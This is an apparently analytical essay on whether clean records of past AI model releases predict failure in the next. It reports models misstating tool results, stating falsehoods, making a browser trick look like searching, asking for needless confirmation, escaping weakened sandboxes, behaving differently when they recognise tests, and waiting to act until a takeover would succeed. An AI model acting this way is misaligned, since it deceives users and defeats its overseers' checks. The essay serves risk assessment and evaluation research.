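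A model that thinks people are checking its conduct may behave unusually well, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality. In the October simulations, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more there than it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, partly because some models also believe they are in a simulation when they are not.

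The newer Claude models' results may overstate their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the October runs. Its successors raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. The same doubt applies to the result for Opus 5.5, the only one of the five models that never tried to deliver malicious code.

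## Are model generations exchangeable?

Before pooling the twelve releases with the thirteenth, someone who has fixed the definition of failure and trusts every entry in the record must also judge that the order of release carries no information about which models fail.

### One failure, first or last

You can use de Finetti's definition as a practical test by asking whether, before seeing any outcomes, you would give the same probability to only the first generation failing as to only the last failing. If you judge a line of thirteen generations exchangeable and a reliable source tells you that exactly one will fail, you must give each generation a one in thirteen chance of being the one that fails.

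The answer feeds directly into the prediction. Let r be the probability that a lone failure among the thirteen would fall on the newest model, and let w₀ and w₁ again be the initial probabilities of no failures and of exactly one. Twelve clean releases followed by a failure make a line with exactly one failure, in last place, so this line has probability r × w₁. Therefore

P(thirteenth fails | twelve clean) = r w₁ ÷ (w₀ + r w₁).

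The formula holds whether or not the line is exchangeable. Exchangeability sets r to 1/13, which gives back the urn formula.

| Chance that a lone failure would be the newest model (r) | Next fails, if no failures and exactly one seemed equally probable | Next fails, if no failures seemed six times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 1/13 (exchangeable) | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| 1/4 | 20.0% | 4.0% |
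| 1/2 | 33.3% | 7.7% |

Passing the test with one failure is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. You might think every generation is equally likely to fail and still expect two failures to fall on neighbouring releases, because a model often shares data and methods with the one before it. FFC is then more probable than FCF, so the line isn't exchangeable for you.

### The case for pooling

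Software engineers faced the same question about families of programs. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, asked how far the good record of earlier products should raise confidence in a new one. They called two products similar if an observer who had seen neither in operation would have no preference when asked which would prove more reliable. The observer can still expect the two to differ in reliability, as two versions of a telephone switch certainly will, even if equally good engineers solved similar problems in building them.

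In Littlewood and Wright's model, each product's failure probability is drawn independently from a single unknown distribution for the whole family. This makes the products exchangeable, but they found that even a very good record then improves confidence in the next product only modestly. They admitted that the assumption is very difficult to validate.

AI models from one developer are arguably similar in this sense. Much the same organisation builds them, using related methods and for related uses. Newer models also do not always get better test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health. Someone who had seen only these results might well have no preference between the two models.

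Anthropic has also deliberately produced misaligned models, but it wrote in its April report that small modifications to its ordinary training did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. If small changes in training make little difference to a model's goals, successive models trained in slightly different ways should have similar goals. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said this significantly limited its confidence in extending the result. It also could not rule out that someone might corrupt one model's training data and make that model very different from its predecessor.

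A developer that cites clean releases as evidence about its next model cannot dismiss failures as peculiar to the models that produced them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the company's August increase in its estimate of misalignment risk to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was therefore using the conduct of earlier models to estimate the risk from a new one.

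### The case against pooling

The most obvious difference between generations is capability. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, and the model completed some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had completed. METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. In November, METR (2026) judged that on tasks whose results can be checked, Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.

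A steady trend across releases supports only the claim that each model resembles its neighbours, which is not enough to justify pooling them all. Exchangeability requires the first release to be as informative about the thirteenth as the twelfth is. This is hard to believe for any failure that depends on what a model can do, because a dozen steps of ordinary size separate the first release from the thirteenth.

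Littlewood and Wright left trends out of their model and called this conservative. They had in mind a trend towards greater reliability, so omitting it could only understate how reliable the next product would be. AI models may instead become less reliable over successive generations, in which case omitting the trend would be optimistic.

Access also grows across generations, and more use and more freedom to act both give a model more opportunities to fail. In April Anthropic wrote that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the models as faster and cheaper than their predecessors, and says the company has expanded the programmes through which outside organisations can apply for Mythos.

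Repairs after failures work in the opposite direction, making later failures less likely. AISI routinely gave models internet access in its cybersecurity tests at the time of the July incident, but Anthropic notes that AISI no longer does. Suppose a line has a 20% chance of failing in each generation until its first failure, and repairs then cut this to 5%. The probability of a failure followed by two clean generations (FCC) is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 18%, while the probability of two clean generations followed by a failure (CCF) is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13%. The line is not exchangeable because the order of the outcomes changes their probability.

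Such repairs don't change the forecast from a clean record. If p changes only in response to a failure, twelve clean releases have the same probability as they would with a constant p, and so do twelve clean releases followed by a failure. Laplace's rule therefore still gives a 1/14 chance that the next release fails. Repairs lower that chance only if developers also learn from near misses and minor faults that aren't counted as failures.

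Rising capability and wider access therefore push r above 1/13, while learning from minor faults pushes it below. These effects could cancel out, but anyone who pools the record for that reason should explain why the effects would be about the same size.

### The first model able to defeat oversight

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the case against pooling furthest. He holds that the first AI able to overpower its overseers will be a new kind of trial, because people can observe and correct the failures of weaker systems, but this AI's failure would kill them. If a failure means a successful takeover, no earlier model could have produced one, so a record of twelve clean releases contains no relevant trials. Laplace's rule then gives the next model a one-half chance of failure, which is only the rule's starting assumption, and the upper bound is 100%.

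Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers, in an example where two dozen things change between the two situations. Developers notice early signs of twelve and create test cases for six more, but the last six surprise them, and a third of their safety measures fail. Yudkowsky thinks that would be enough to kill everyone. His critics reply that measures which fail for different reasons can back one another up, so it may be enough for two thirds of them to work.

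Those who expect gradual change still accept that there will be a first critical case. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of sudden and gradual progress in AI, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of sliding between the two claims. The same discussion includes the proposal that people could align or control each system with help from slightly weaker ones, and so never face a superintelligence unaided.

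Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, objects that it is not a strong argument to say only that safety measures must work in a situation where nobody could test them. One must also say how that situation is different. He agrees with Yudkowsky about one difference. If AIs might be working against their developers, their good behaviour while they could not seize power is poor evidence about what they will do once they can. But he sees no reason to expect two dozen changes at once, because machine learning does not normally produce so many large discontinuities.

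Much of this disagreement is about whether to use the record of takeovers or the record of attempts. The probability of a takeover is the chance that a model tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Past models had almost no chance of succeeding, so the absence of takeovers is almost no evidence about how likely models are to try. If change is gradual, though, some models will have a small chance of success, and reckless ones among them may try and fail. Generations might then be roughly exchangeable for attempts, even though they are not for successes.

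That argument fails for a model that waits to act until it would succeed. Anthropic considered this case in April and thought it very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see less careful failures first. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still used experience with earlier models as an argument about Mythos 5, but it also listed as a limitation that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale."

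### What the order of a record can reveal

A record of twelve model releases without a failure cannot show whether the releases are exchangeable, because reordering them leaves the record unchanged. If every release had an 11% chance of failure, all twelve would succeed about 25% of the time. If the chance of failure instead rose by two percentage points with each release, from zero to 22%, all twelve would succeed about 24% of the time. The record is therefore little help in choosing between a constant and a rising failure rate, yet the thirteenth model has an 11% chance of failure if the rate is constant and 24% if it is rising.

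With one failure, the order of the record can vary, but there is still too little data to test exchangeability. If the twelve releases are exchangeable, a single failure has a 1 in 12 chance (8.3%) of falling on the last one, so even that result would miss the conventional 5% level. Two failures would have only a 1 in 66 chance (1.5%) of falling on the last two releases. The two Claude models with known incidents against real people or systems, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, are fourth and ninth in the list of twelve. Their average position is 6.5, the middle of the list. This is consistent with exchangeability, but a test with two failures could detect only an extreme trend.

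Graded scores contain more information, and a permutation test can use it. An analyst chooses a measure of trend, such as the correlation between a model's score and its place in the order of release, and calculates it for the real order and then for every possible order of the scores. If the scores are exchangeable, all orders are equally probable, so the share of orders with a trend at least as strong as the real one is the probability of seeing such a trend by chance. The test needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Twelve different scores have 479,001,600 possible orders, so in practice a computer samples a few thousand.

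With twelve releases the test has low power, so it often misses a real trend. Suppose the scores rise along a straight line, with normally distributed scatter around it, and the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the line rises by one standard deviation of the scatter between the first release and the twelfth, the test detects the rise only about a quarter of the time. The rise must be about two and a half standard deviations for the test to detect it four times in five. Finding no trend is therefore weak support for pooling.

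### Trends in recent models

One small set of scores does rise in order of release. cheema compares Mythos 5.2 with three earlier models on how often awareness of being tested shaped a choice in audit transcripts. A judge scored the evidence for this in each transcript from 1 to 10, and the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

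Four scores have 24 possible orders, and only one rises throughout, so the chance of this result under exchangeability is 4.2%. Counting a steady fall as equally noteworthy doubles it to 8.3%. Even that figure is too low if people singled out the measure because it had risen. cheema also found Anthropic's reporting of these figures confusing. Awareness of tests affects how far one can trust other scores, but it is not itself a failure.

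A more direct measure of misconduct has fallen. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the improvement.

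The fall is large, but three scores will come out in falling order one time in six by chance, so no permutation test on three releases could reach the 5% level. The gap between 39% and 3.1% doesn't refute exchangeability on its own either, since exchangeable generations can have very different scores. It matters whether anyone could have predicted which generation would score lower. A developer that had trained its newer models to stay inside their sandboxes would have expected the fall, so for that developer the order of the releases was informative before the scores were known.

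The same test may also measure something different in newer generations. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. It is therefore also unclear from the sandbox scores whether newer models behave better or only recognise tests more often.

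The longest recent series measures capability at another developer, OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released measurements of how well the company's base models predict text before any further training, using log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

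At the newer rate, as much change happens in seven weeks as used to happen in a year. Arguments from continuity depend on the next model being about as close to its predecessor as earlier models were to theirs. By this measure, that stopped being true in early 2026.

The reasons for the change are disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved its problems and released the accumulated research all at once. If so, the jump may not be repeated, and the models after it could resemble one another. If progress has instead sped up permanently, even neighbouring models will be less alike than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI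 had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. In any case, better prediction is a measure of capability and does not directly measure whether a model will misuse it.

### Partial exchangeability

A person who cannot treat all the generations alike can use partial exchangeability, which de Finetti described in 1938. Suppose twelve releases fall into three classes of four. The person must give the same probability to any two records with the same number of failures in each class, but moving a failure from one class to another may change the probability.

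If each class could go on indefinitely, a version of de Finetti's theorem applies. The person may reason as if each class had its own unknown failure probability, say a, b and c, with a joint prior μ over the three. The probability of twelve clean releases is then

∫ (1 − a)⁴ (1 − b)⁴ (1 − c)⁴ dμ(a, b, c).

The prior determines how much evidence one class provides about another. If a, b and c are always equal under μ, the whole line is exchangeable. If they are independent under μ, clean releases in the first two classes are no evidence about the third.

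If the classes are independent, a thirteenth model in the third class has only four relevant predecessors, so the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, compared with 22% for the pooled record. Laplace's estimate rises from 7.1% to 16.7%. If the new model belongs to none of the classes, there is no bound.

Most people's opinions will lie between full pooling and independence. Suppose someone gives even odds to the two, with uniform priors in each case. The probability of twelve clean releases is 1/13 under pooling and (1/5)³, or 1/125, under three independent classes. After the clean record, the probability that pooling is right rises to 91%. The next model in the third class then has an 8.0% chance of failure, and a model in a new class has an 11.2% chance.

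The clean record's apparent support for pooling comes almost entirely from the uniform priors. Under those priors failures are likely, so three separate clean runs look like a remarkable coincidence. Someone who expected few failures from the start would not be surprised by the clean runs and would barely change their opinion about pooling.

### Which class does the next model belong to?

The choice of classes is disputable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This suggests dividing a record into reasoning and non-reasoning models. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. GPT-5.2 reasons, as its successors do, but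 the quality of its base model would put it in a class with GPT-4.

Philosophers have discussed this reference class problem since John Venn raised it in 1866. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as arising when one individual belongs to two classes with different frequencies and neither class contains the other. In an example they retell, only 10 of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one counts him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

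Mythos 5.2 is in much the same position as Alfred. If failure means unsanctioned action against real people or systems, two of twelve Claude models are known to have failed. The Laplace figure for Mythos 5.2 as another Claude model is therefore 3/14, or 21%. Using only the three earlier Mythos models, one of which failed, the figure is 2/5, or 40%. The three most recent models before Mythos 5.2, which are Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, have no known failures, which gives 1/5, or 20%. The two smaller classes share Mythos 5.1, but neither contains the other.

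Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. In Roth and Tolbert's life insurance example, nobody else is identical to the customer in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ, and can choose them in many ways. Similarly, no past model has the same training, capability and access as the next one.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. If two forecasting methods often disagree, forecasters can use the outcomes of those cases to correct at least one method. A hospital that forecasts readmissions for thousands of patients can do this, but a developer that releases a new model every few months cannot. Each disagreement about the next generation produces only one outcome, and the models will be old by the time enough outcomes have accumulated. The choice between 20% and 40% for Mythos 5.2 therefore has to rest on an argument about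 what causes such failures, such as whether the Mythos models share a flaw that recent training has removed.

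## When failure probabilities vary at random between generations

A developer's training might occasionally produce a badly flawed model, with no advance sign of which one it will be. Generations that vary in this way can still be exchangeable. The variation does little harm to a forecast based on one result per generation, but a great deal to one that counts individual uses.

### Twelve fixed but unequal probabilities

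Suppose the twelve past generations had fixed failure probabilities p₁ to p₁₂, not all equal, with average p̄. The exact bound of 22.1% came from setting (1 − p)¹² equal to 5%, which assumes a single p. It still holds for p̄, because unequal probabilities make a clean record less likely than equal probabilities with the same average.

To see why, take two generations with probabilities p̄ + d and p̄ − d. The chance that both are clean is

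(1 − p̄ − d)(1 − p̄ + d) = (1 − p̄)² − d²,

which is largest when d is zero. In a line of twelve, replacing any two unequal probabilities with their average therefore raises the chance of a clean record and leaves p̄ as it was. The chance is highest when no unequal pair remains, so

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂) ≤ (1 − p̄)¹².

If p̄ is above 22.1%, the right-hand side is below 5%, and the true chance of a clean record is lower still. The difference is often small. Six generations with no chance of failure and six with a 20% chance produce a clean record 26.2% of the time, compared with 28.2% for twelve generations with a 10% chance each.

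The rule of three also holds here. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of no failures in twelve generations is at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the twelve failure probabilities. That chance is below 5% once s exceeds three, meaning the average failure probability exceeds 25%.

The bound only weakly constrains the failure probability of any single generation. If one of the twelve had a 95% chance of failing and the other eleven had none, the record would still be clean one time in twenty. The average does not include the thirteenth generation, so extending the bound to it requires an assumption about where the probabilities come from.

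### Probabilities from a common source

The simplest such assumption is that each p is drawn independently from one unknown distribution, as Littlewood and Wright assumed for similar software products. The resulting hierarchical model has three levels, from lowest to highest: the distribution of outcomes for a given p, the distribution of p, and a prior over the possible distributions of p.

Let m be the mean of the distribution. Before anyone knows which p a generation has drawn, its chance of failing is m. The draws are independent, so for a given distribution the chance of twelve clean generations is (1 − m)¹², which doesn't depend on the distribution's spread or shape.

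For example, one developer's models might all have a 10% chance of failure. Each model from a second developer might be equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20% chance of failure. Each model from a third might have a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being certain to fail. All three developers have a 28.2% chance of twelve clean releases, and a 10% chance that the next release fails. The earlier figure of 26.2% was for a line with exactly six risky generations. Random draws sometimes produce fewer risky generations, and the higher chance of a clean record in those lines accounts for the difference.

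Anyone who gives equal weight to every value of m can therefore repeat Laplace's calculation with m in place of p and get the same probability, 1/14, for the thirteenth generation.

The 22.1% confidence bound also applies to m. Unlike p̄, m is the thirteenth generation's chance of failure under this model, so the bound applies to the next release.

The equal weights have to be on m itself. In one example, Littlewood and Wright instead spread their prior evenly over the two parameters of a beta distribution, which gave the first trial a 24% chance of failure, compared with Laplace's 50%. Such a prior changes the forecast only because it weights the possible values of the mean differently.

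With only one mark per generation, even a thousand marks would let us estimate only m, not how much the generations vary. That variation still matters to someone choosing between an old model and a new one. If one generation in ten is certain to fail and the rest are harmless, an old model with a clean mark must be harmless, while its successor has a 10% chance of failing. If every generation has the same 10% chance of failing, the old model is no safer than the new one.

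### Pooling uses instead of generations

Suppose each of the twelve generations handled a million requests without a failure. Pooling the twelve million requests and applying the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in four million requests for the next model, but this treats requests to the same model as if each were independent evidence about its successor. In a longer version of their study, *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (1996), Littlewood and Wright warned that assuming identical reliability gives overly optimistic results.

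Their formula for the variance shows by how much. Let q be a generation's chance of failure per request, with mean q̄ and variance v across generations. The number of failures in n requests to one generation then has variance

n q̄(1 − q̄) + n(n − 1)v.

Independent requests would give only the first term. The second arises because all n requests share one value of q, and it grows with the square of n. Dividing v by q̄(1 − q̄) gives ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two requests to the same generation. The variance is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent requests. So n requests to each of k generations are as informative about q̄ as

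kn ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent requests. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

| Requests to each of twelve generations | Total requests | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 603 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,092 |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 1,188 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000,000 | 1,200 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 1,200 here. The first hundred requests to each model provide half of that, and the last 990,000 add about 1%. One more generation would add 100 to the effective sample size.

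When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 means that once a model has failed on one request, it has about a 1% chance of failing on any other.

With 1,200 in place of twelve million, the rule of three gives a bound on q̄ of 0.25%, ten thousand times higher. This is only a rough guide, because with no failures the exact bound depends on the shape of q's distribution. If each generation is either harmless or flawed, a correlation of 0.01 allows up to 22.1% of generations to be flawed, with each flawed one failing on about 1.3% of requests, and the bound on q̄ is 0.28%. If q follows a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.03%. In the harmless-or-flawed case, the next generation can still have up to a 22.1% chance of being flawed, the same limit that twelve clean marks gave without any count of requests.

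Actual correlations can be much lower than 0.01. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often four successive OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and another model graded the final response in each.

| Prohibited output, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
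|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The four rates for hate imply a correlation of about 0.00007, although four values are too few for a good estimate. At that correlation, no generation can count for more than about 13,000 independent responses, however many people use it. The 1.3 million conversations then count as only about 51,000 independent ones as evidence about the next model's rate. The rates for self-harm hardly differ, so pooling them would lose much less evidence. The rates for non-violent wrongdoing fall from each generation to the next, which looks more like drift than random variation.

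### Three clean products and a fourth

Littlewood and Wright worked through a case in which three earlier products had each handled ten million demands without a failure, and asked whether a fourth would do the same. They modelled each product's failure probability per demand as a draw from a beta distribution with unknown parameters a and b. They tried twelve priors for a and b, and the table shows five of them.

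| Prior | No evidence | Three earlier products clean | Fourth product itself clean so far | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1, b from 1 to 2 | 6.2% | 75.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| a from 0 to 1, b from 1 to 1,000 | 9.9% | 75.0% | 93.6% | 98.3% |
| Family average at most 1 in 1,000 | 18.2% | 75.5% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Family average at most 1 in 100,000 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| a and b almost exactly known | 87.0% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

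Each percentage is the chance that the fourth product handles its next ten million demands without a failure. "Clean so far" means it has already handled ten million without one.

Given the three earlier products, the fourth had about a 75% chance of success under nine of the twelve priors. The other three priors were strong. One treated the distribution as almost exactly known, so the earlier products added no information about it. The other two assumed such a low average failure probability that the fourth product was almost certain to succeed anyway. After ten million failure-free demands on the fourth product itself, its chance of success was over 90% under every prior.

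Littlewood and Wright thought the earlier products' record was still useful because it costs a developer little or nothing. Under the first prior in the table, adding that record to the fourth product's record cut the fourth product's estimated chance of failure from about 4% to 1%.

They conjectured that 75% was one case of a general limit. If k − 1 products have each survived X demands, the chance that the next one also survives X demands may approach (k − 1)/k as X grows. They gave no proof, but a short argument works for priors that spread a evenly from zero upwards. For a given a, the chance that a product survives a large number X of demands is roughly proportional to X^(−a). The chance that k − 1 products all survive is then roughly proportional to X^(−(k−1)a), and averaging this over a gives about 1/((k − 1) ln X). The average for k products is about 1/(k ln X). The chance that the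 next product survives is the second average divided by the first, which is about (k − 1)/k.

For a thirteenth generation after twelve clean ones, the limit is 12/13, or 92.3%. The chance of failure is therefore 1/13, or 7.7%, slightly above Laplace's 7.1%. The beta-prior rule gives the same result with one imaginary failure and no imaginary clean releases. By the rank argument, 1/13 is also the chance that the newest of thirteen models has the worst score. More use of the old generations cannot lower the figure further, since the limit already assumes unlimited use.

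The same argument explains why a product's own record is so much more informative. A product that has survived X demands must reach 2X in total to survive another X, so its chance of doing so is about ln X ÷ ln 2X. For ten million demands, this is 95.9%, as in the first row of the table, and it approaches 100% as X grows. If twelve earlier products also had clean records, the chance would be about 99.7%.

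The average failure probability per demand is a poor summary of such results. After three clean products, the first two priors in the table gave the fourth product average failure probabilities of 1.4% and 0.016% per demand. These averages differ ninetyfold, but both priors gave the product the same 75% chance of surviving ten million demands. A product that failed on 0.016% of demands would almost certainly fail within ten million. A minority of bad products accounts for most of each average, while the 75% chance of survival comes mostly from the good products.

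### More products or more tests

Littlewood and Wright also asked in their 1996 report how best to divide a fixed number of tests between earlier products. They considered a simple family in which each product is either perfect (it never fails) or has a known small chance of failing each test. The share of perfect products is unknown.

Whether it is better to test one product or divide the tests between two depends on the prior and the number of tests. Suppose someone's prior is equivalent to having seen one perfect product and twenty flawed ones, and they can test two more products before judging a third. If a flawed product would have a 13.5% chance of passing every available test, it is better to use all the tests on one product. If it passes them all, the odds that the third is perfect rise by 22%, compared with 15% if each product passes half the tests. With five times as many tests,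 dividing them evenly is better because more tests of one product add no information once it is clear whether that product is perfect. If all the tests are passed, dividing them nearly triples the odds, while using them on one product only doubles the odds. For people who expect most products to be perfect, dividing the tests evenly is always better.

In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) studied the same kind of family using conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only part of a prior and accepts the worst answer consistent with it. In their example, the assessor is initially 95% confident that at least 90% of the products from a process are perfect, and 90% confident that at least 99% are. Every product tested then passes all its tests.

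| Chance that a flawed product fails a test | Products | Tests of each | Doubt that 90% are perfect (initially 5%) | Doubt that 99% are perfect (initially 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 10,000 | 4.96% | 10.0% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.90% | 7.9% |
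| 1 in a million | 50 | 10,000 | 4.80% | 9.8% |

In the first three rows, running a hundred times as many tests on each product made almost no difference, while going from 10 products to 50 cut the first doubt by a factor of more than forty. A product that fails one test in a thousand has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 tests, so little doubt remained for the extra tests to remove. In the last three rows, longer testing helps more than adding products, because a product that fails one test in a million will usually pass 10,000 tests, so fifty such passes prove little.

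The advantage of more generations therefore holds only for flaws that ordinary use would reveal. For those flaws, applying the same formulas to twelve clean AI models reduces the doubt that at least 90% of the developer's models are free of the flaw from 5% to 1.7%, and the doubt that at least 99% are from 10% to 6.8%. A developer with twelve generations cannot quickly acquire fifty. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that building many systems is far more work than running many tests, and that very many earlier products are unlikely to be available.

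They also found that an assessor who states only one of the two doubts learns nothing. The worst prior consistent with a 5% doubt about the 90% level puts all its weight at or just below that level. A clean record is equally likely under values so close together, so the doubt stays at 5% however many products pass.

### The same model with different users

So far we have given each generation a single failure probability, but that probability also depends on how people use the model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about reliability should name the users and conditions it covers. Software engineers describe these with an operational profile, which lists the demands users make and how often they make each one. Two people running the same program can have very different chances of failure if one of them often does something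 that triggers a fault.

In Zhao's example from a hierarchical model of language-model reliability, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If four in five of a user's questions resembled the first set, that user would get correct answers about 84% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 62% of the time. This difference in accuracy between two users of the same model is larger than many differences between successive models.

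Littlewood and Wright allowed for this in 1996 by treating each combination of a product and an environment as one member of the family. Their figures then apply to a single product that has worked perfectly in three environments and is about to enter a fourth. If the observer has no reason to expect one environment to be harder than another, the chance that the product will handle ten million demands in the new one without failing is again about 75%. On this view, a model with a clean record as a chatbot would count partly as a new trial when a developer lets it run a company's computers.

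The failure rate can also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during the deployments, so users did not cause all of the weekly changes. Zhao would count such an update as a reason to reassess the evidence, along with changes to a model's weights, filters or sources of information. Counting a generation as one trial averages over these changes within its deployment.

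Zhao also warns that dependence between conversations can make 2,000 observations much less informative than 2,000 independent ones. Conversations may share a user, an outage or a retrieved document, which reduces the effective sample size even within a single generation.

### Testing the new generation itself

Littlewood and Wright's results suggest that the best evidence about a new model comes from the model itself, but a developer wants to know its failure rate before releasing it. Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast that rate. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last response and had the new model write another. The rate of misbehaviour in the new responses was their forecast of the rate after release.

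The researchers compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest use of a record, which is to assume that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The forecasts covered twenty kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers revised them after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
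|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was more accurate than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. For the typical kind, both methods were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the true rate had changed by at least that factor, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed by less. The old rates are therefore a good guide when little changes, but an evaluator who relies on them alone can't foresee a larger change. Simulation did predict that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about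 three times as often as its predecessor.

Simulation's worst error was on the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. Across three releases, simulation also correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test prompts, which the company had selected because they had caused trouble before.

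Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests, but nearly all of the traditional evaluations. Outside evaluators, who lack OpenAI's data, can replay public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with public conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

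Severe failures are mostly too rare for this method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one message in 200,000. An entirely new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be noticed. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses. The rule of three would have given one in 233,000, but it assumes that a single occurrence is enough to reveal a new kind. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and allowed for as many as ten new kinds.

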